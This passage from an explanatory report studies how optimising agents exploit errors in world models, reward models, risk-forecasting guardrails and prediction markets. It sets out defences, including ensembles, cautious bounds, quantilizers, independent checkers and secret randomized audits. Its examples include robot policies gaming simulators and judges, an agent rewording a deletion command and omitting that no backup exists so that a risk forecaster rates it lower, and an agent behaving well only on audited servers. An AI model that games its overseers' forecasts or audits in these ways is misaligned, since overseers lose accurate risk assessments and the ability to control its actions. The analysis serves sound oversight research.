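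Newer world models for robots still have errors of this kind. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested one on 484 robot action sequences that had failed in a simulator. The model gave 79% of them a value above 0.5, the researchers' cutoff for predicted success. Overall, it separated successes from failures no better than chance.

Several teams have seen robots learn to exploit such errors. In some comparison runs in *PlayWorld* (2026), training improved the robot's results in the world model while its real success rate fell. In *World-VLA-Loop* (2026), a robot meant to grasp a cube initially learned to move in front of it, because the world model did not represent the positions accurately enough. The problem tends to grow as training proceeds. According to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a fixed simulator fails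 most often in the states that a changed policy visits.

Training in an imperfect model can still help. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to improve a robot policy on a set of simulated tasks. Each method used 2,500 runs in the actual test environment. The table gives success rates.

| Training | All tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond imitation | 40.5% | 13.8% |
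| Directly in the test environment | 44.6% | 14.6% |
| In a fixed world model | 50.9% | 13.8% |
| In WoVR's updated world model | 69.5% | 35.8% |

Even the fixed world model raised the average, though it gave no benefit on long tasks. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual results on one task, swinging up a jointed pendulum. The paper suggests that a short planning horizon and frequent replanning limited how much the planner could exploit forecast errors.

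### How far ahead an imperfect model is safe

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a world model as exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that actually performs better. The paper proves that if an agent can make small adjustments to its policy in every direction, every world model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or rates them all the same. This remains true even if the agent may choose only among policies that are close to the best.

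The theorem establishes that such a pair exists. It doesn't show that training will find the pair or that the loss will be large. The paper therefore also asks when the model and reality cannot both disagree about a pair of policies by more than a tolerance ε. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, this holds up to an effective planning horizon of

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2,

where δ is the model's largest error in the probabilities of the next state. If ε is 1 and δ is 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Reducing the error a hundredfold, to 0.0001, extends it only to 101 steps.

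Since δ is the worst error for any state and action, good average accuracy does not improve the guarantee. If the model is nearly perfect but has an error of 0.5 on one billing server, δ is 0.5 and the safe horizon is about 2.4 steps. An audit may come thousands of actions after a deletion, so this guarantee is of little use for delayed harm.

### Learned reward models

A reward model forecasts how an evaluator would rate a result, and training can exploit its errors too. Heath cites a finding by Gao and colleagues that as training against a reward model continues, performance on a more trusted measure rises and then falls. A plausible reason is that the early gains come from real improvements that both measures detect. Once the agent has made those, it can raise its reward further only by exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

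Training shopping chatbots on immediate ratings went well past the peak, since the chatbots pleased simulated customers but left them worse off than if they had bought nothing.

Errors may be especially easy to exploit when results are hard to check. In *Wan-R1* (2026), researchers trained a video generator to show the solution to a maze and used a general vision-language model to judge the videos. The generator learned to exploit the judge, but training was stable when the researchers calculated rewards directly from the path in the video. *Reward as An Agent for Embodied World Models* (2026) similarly reports that some generated videos of robots scored highly despite failing the task. It attributes this to reward systems designed for general video, which cannot properly evaluate a robot's work.

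### Descriptions written to reassure

An agent can also get a lower forecast for the same action by changing what the forecaster reads. "Remove expired temporary records" sounds safer than "delete last year's billing logs", though both may describe the same command. Suppose the wording randomly shifts the forecast by about one percentage point. An agent that tries 100 descriptions and keeps the one with the lowest forecast will lower the forecast by about 2.5 points without reducing the risk, whereas a search among different actions might find a safer one.

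If training rewards low forecasts, it strengthens whatever phrases happened to precede them and rewards leaving out the fact that no backup exists, even if the agent never planned to influence the forecast.

The overseer can remove much of this incentive by giving the forecaster the command and the state of the server instead of the agent's account of them. Liang and colleagues did something similar when they kept the chatbot's conversation out of their simulator's prompt. But the forecaster then loses any true and useful information in the agent's explanation, except claims it can verify.

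Detailed feedback has a similar tradeoff. An explanation of why the guardrail blocked an action can help the agent find a safer plan, but during training it can also teach the agent which details to omit. Ha and Schmidhuber's agent could read the world model's entire internal state, which they thought made the model easier to exploit.

### Proposers who move a market price

When the forecast comes from a market, the party that wants approval may be able to trade in that market. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, considers organisations that approve a proposal if traders price the organisation's asset at least 2% higher with the proposal than without it. The post describes several incentives to raise that price without creating the value it is supposed to measure.

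In one example, a consultant asks for $1 million for work the organisation does not need. Keeping the market price high enough for approval costs the consultant $400,000 in losses to better-informed traders, leaving a profit of $600,000. The organisation's loss is spread over many holders, few of whom have much reason to oppose the proposal. If the proposal is rejected, the market cancels the bets that depended on approval, so a failed attempt costs little. Another proposer promises useful work that would cost $180,000, but can get the proposal approved for $120,000 in trading losses and has a reason to skip the work.

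A vague proposal can discourage sceptics from betting against it. In the post's example, a sceptic is 60% sure that a proposal with confidential terms is bad. Betting against it would gain $26,000 if the sceptic is right and lose $60,000 if the hidden terms turn out to be good, an average loss of $8,400. The sceptic therefore doesn't bet, and the price remains too high.

Even an accurate price can reward bad behaviour. If a supplier threatens to withdraw its services unless the organisation overpays, paying may be better than refusing, and market prices will correctly reflect this. A policy of never paying might be better over time because it would discourage threats, but the market compares only paying and refusing in this one case.

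The post recommends enforceable promises, easier betting against proposals, some random decisions, and reviewers who reject vague or threatening proposals. But the reviewers could approve their own harmful proposals and block others. A reader doubted that the problem is serious in practice, arguing that if one such proposal passed, traders would expect more and cut the asset's price by much more than the amount taken. If a proposal took 1% or 2% of an organisation's value, he would cut his own valuation by 5% to 10%. The post's figures are invented, so they illustrate the incentives but aren't evidence of how often anyone acts on them.

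An agent that proposes plans to a market has the same incentives if it can trade or influence someone who does. Barring it from trading would prevent it from supporting the price directly, but it could still make vague proposals or threats.

### Penalties where forecasters disagree

One defence is to train an ensemble of several forecasters and trust their average less when they disagree. Suppose five forecasters put the risk from a deletion at 1%, 1%, 1%, 2% and 15%. The average is 4%, which is below the guardrail's 5% threshold, so the deletion would be allowed. If the overseer adds the standard deviation of the five forecasts, about 5.5 points, the total is 9.5% and the guardrail blocks the deletion.

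The same idea can protect training. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes MOReL, a 2020 method that treats transitions as dead ends when its model is very uncertain about them, so the agent gains nothing by taking them. MOReL has strong guarantees on how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best one.

This defence rejects good actions along with bad ones, because unfamiliar actions cause disagreement whether or not they are harmful. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes the choice of threshold as an open question. A strict threshold discards useful simulated experience, and a loose one admits states the model can't predict. An ensemble also multiplies the computation required.

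Agreement is weak evidence of accuracy if the forecasters learned from the same data. If none of the five accounts for the audit, they may all forecast a 1% risk, and the penalty will be close to zero. The three models that forecast their success on coding tasks were usually wrong even when they agreed.

Adding randomness to the world model, as Ha and Schmidhuber did, also makes errors harder to exploit and takes fewer resources. Their agents scored higher in the game when the temperature, which controls the randomness, was 1.15 than when it was 1.00 or 1.30, although scores varied widely between games. They could identify the best setting only by testing the agents in the game, and an overseer may have no safe way to run a similar test.

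### Cautious bounds

An overseer can also judge each action by a pessimistic estimate, such as the forecast risk plus two standard deviations of its error. For benefits, the pessimistic estimate is a lower bound. In the coin example, the errors on the noisy labels had a standard deviation of about 8, so the box labelled 60 has a lower bound of about 44. The box with the exact label of 50 then correctly ranks higher.

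But a bound that is reliable for a single action becomes unreliable when that action is chosen because it looks best among many. A 95% bound that fails for 5% of actions will fail for about 50 in 1,000, and a search for low bounds will tend to find those 50. To have 95% confidence that all 1,000 bounds hold, the overseer would have to raise the margin from about 1.6σ to 3.9σ. With an error (σ) of one percentage point and a 5% threshold, the guardrail would then allow only actions with a forecast risk below about 1.1%.

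Bounds calculated this way also assume the overseer knows the size of the errors, which is hardest to estimate for unfamiliar actions. The Bayesian harm bound holds for every proposed action at once, but only if the true theory is among the candidate theories.

### Limits on how hard the agent optimises

The overseer can restrict the search without changing the forecaster. A quantilizer starts with actions from a trusted source, such as the plans experienced engineers would propose. It ranks them by forecast and picks one at random from the top fraction q, instead of taking the highest-ranked one.

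No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted source, so

expected harm ≤ (expected harm from the trusted source) / q.

If the engineers' plans do unforeseen harm once in 10,000 cases, choosing at random from the top 10% limits the rate to one in 1,000, and choosing at random from the top 1% limits it to one in 100. These limits hold however wrong the forecasts are. The forecasts for the chosen plans remain too optimistic, because even if all the plans were equally good, the top 1% would look better than they are by an average of about 2.7σ.

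A quantilizer performs less well than it could because it often passes over the best plan and never uses one that the trusted source would not produce. Someone must also know that source's rate of harm, including harm that appears months later. The guarantee weakens quickly if the agent quantilizes each step separately. With q at 10%, a particular sequence of 50 actions could become up to 10⁵⁰ times as likely as it is under the trusted source, so the method has to select among whole plans.

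Short training horizons, as in MONA, are another limit on optimisation, and the Camera Dropbox experiments provide some evidence that they work. Developers can also stop training before true performance starts to fall. To know when to stop, they need a measure of performance that the agent has not been trained against.

### A separate forecaster for checking

That measure could come from a second forecaster that developers use only for checking. Suppose an agent picks whichever of 100 equally good actions forecaster A rates highest. A's forecast for that action is too favourable by 2.5σ on average. If forecaster B's errors are independent of A's, B's forecast for the same action is unbiased, and developers can detect much of A's overestimate by comparing the two.

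If the two forecasters have errors of the same size with correlation ρ, B's forecast will be too favourable by ρ × 2.5σ. At a correlation of 0.8, that is 2σ, so B would reveal little of the error. Two copies of a model, or two models trained on the same records, may be about as poor a check. Pairing a language model with a different kind of forecaster, such as a restore test, should help more.

The check also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If developers train ten agents and keep the one that B rates best, they are also selecting for B's errors. They can report B's verdict rarely or replace B after a set number of uses, but both options have substantial drawbacks. Training directly on B's verdicts would defeat the purpose of the check, and Arun gives a similar warning about recursive forecasts.

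### Audits against real outcomes

All of these defences rely on forecasts or on assumptions about their errors. An audit compares the forecasts with what happened, in cases where it is practical for the overseer to find out. For the log requests, the company could secretly copy the logs on some servers before the agent deletes them. If the auditors later ask for the missing records, the company restores them and counts the deletion as harmful.

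The company should choose these servers at random from the ones where the agent proposes deletions, because past deletions would not reveal errors the agent has since learned to exploit. The agent also must not be able to tell which servers have copies, or it might behave well only on those.

Audits are slow and need large samples. In the opening example, the best of 1,000 actions had an average forecast risk of 2.8% and a true risk of 6%. In 200 audits, the company would expect about six harmful deletions if the forecasts were right and 12 at the true risk of 6%, a difference that chance could hide. Each audit also takes three months and uses up the disk space that the deletion was meant to free. For irreversible harms, there may be no safe cases to observe.

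The robot experiments provide the best evidence that real outcomes can correct a forecaster's errors. In WoVR, Jiang and colleagues used 1,500 real runs to build the world model and another 1,000, collected with the improved policy, to update it. Their method also had a better simulator and started some simulated runs near the difficult part of a task, so the success rates do not measure the effect of the update alone.

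Xu and colleagues tested more directly which outcomes are most useful. They altered successful robot demonstrations in controlled ways, executed the altered versions, and trained the world model on both the failures and the successes. The model then rated 30% of failures as successes, compared with 80% after the same amount of training on the standard data. It also distinguished failures from successes better, with an AUROC of 0.74 instead of 0.50, but it wrongly predicted failure for 38% of successful runs, up from 31%. Three repeats of the training gave less improvement, and across all four runs the model rated an average of 38% of failures as successes.

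In a matched comparison, these altered demonstrations widened the gap between the model's values for successes and failures to 0.124, compared with only 0.014 for fresh failures by the robot's own policy. An overseer may therefore learn more by testing small variations of a safe action, such as the same deletion with and without a backup, than by waiting for the agent to fail.

Audits have to include successes as well as failures, because a model that predicts failure for nearly every run will look accurate if it is tested only on failures. On a set of longer tasks that supplied none of the altered demonstrations, the repaired model rated only 2.5% of failures as successes, but it also predicted failure for 99.4% of the runs that succeeded.
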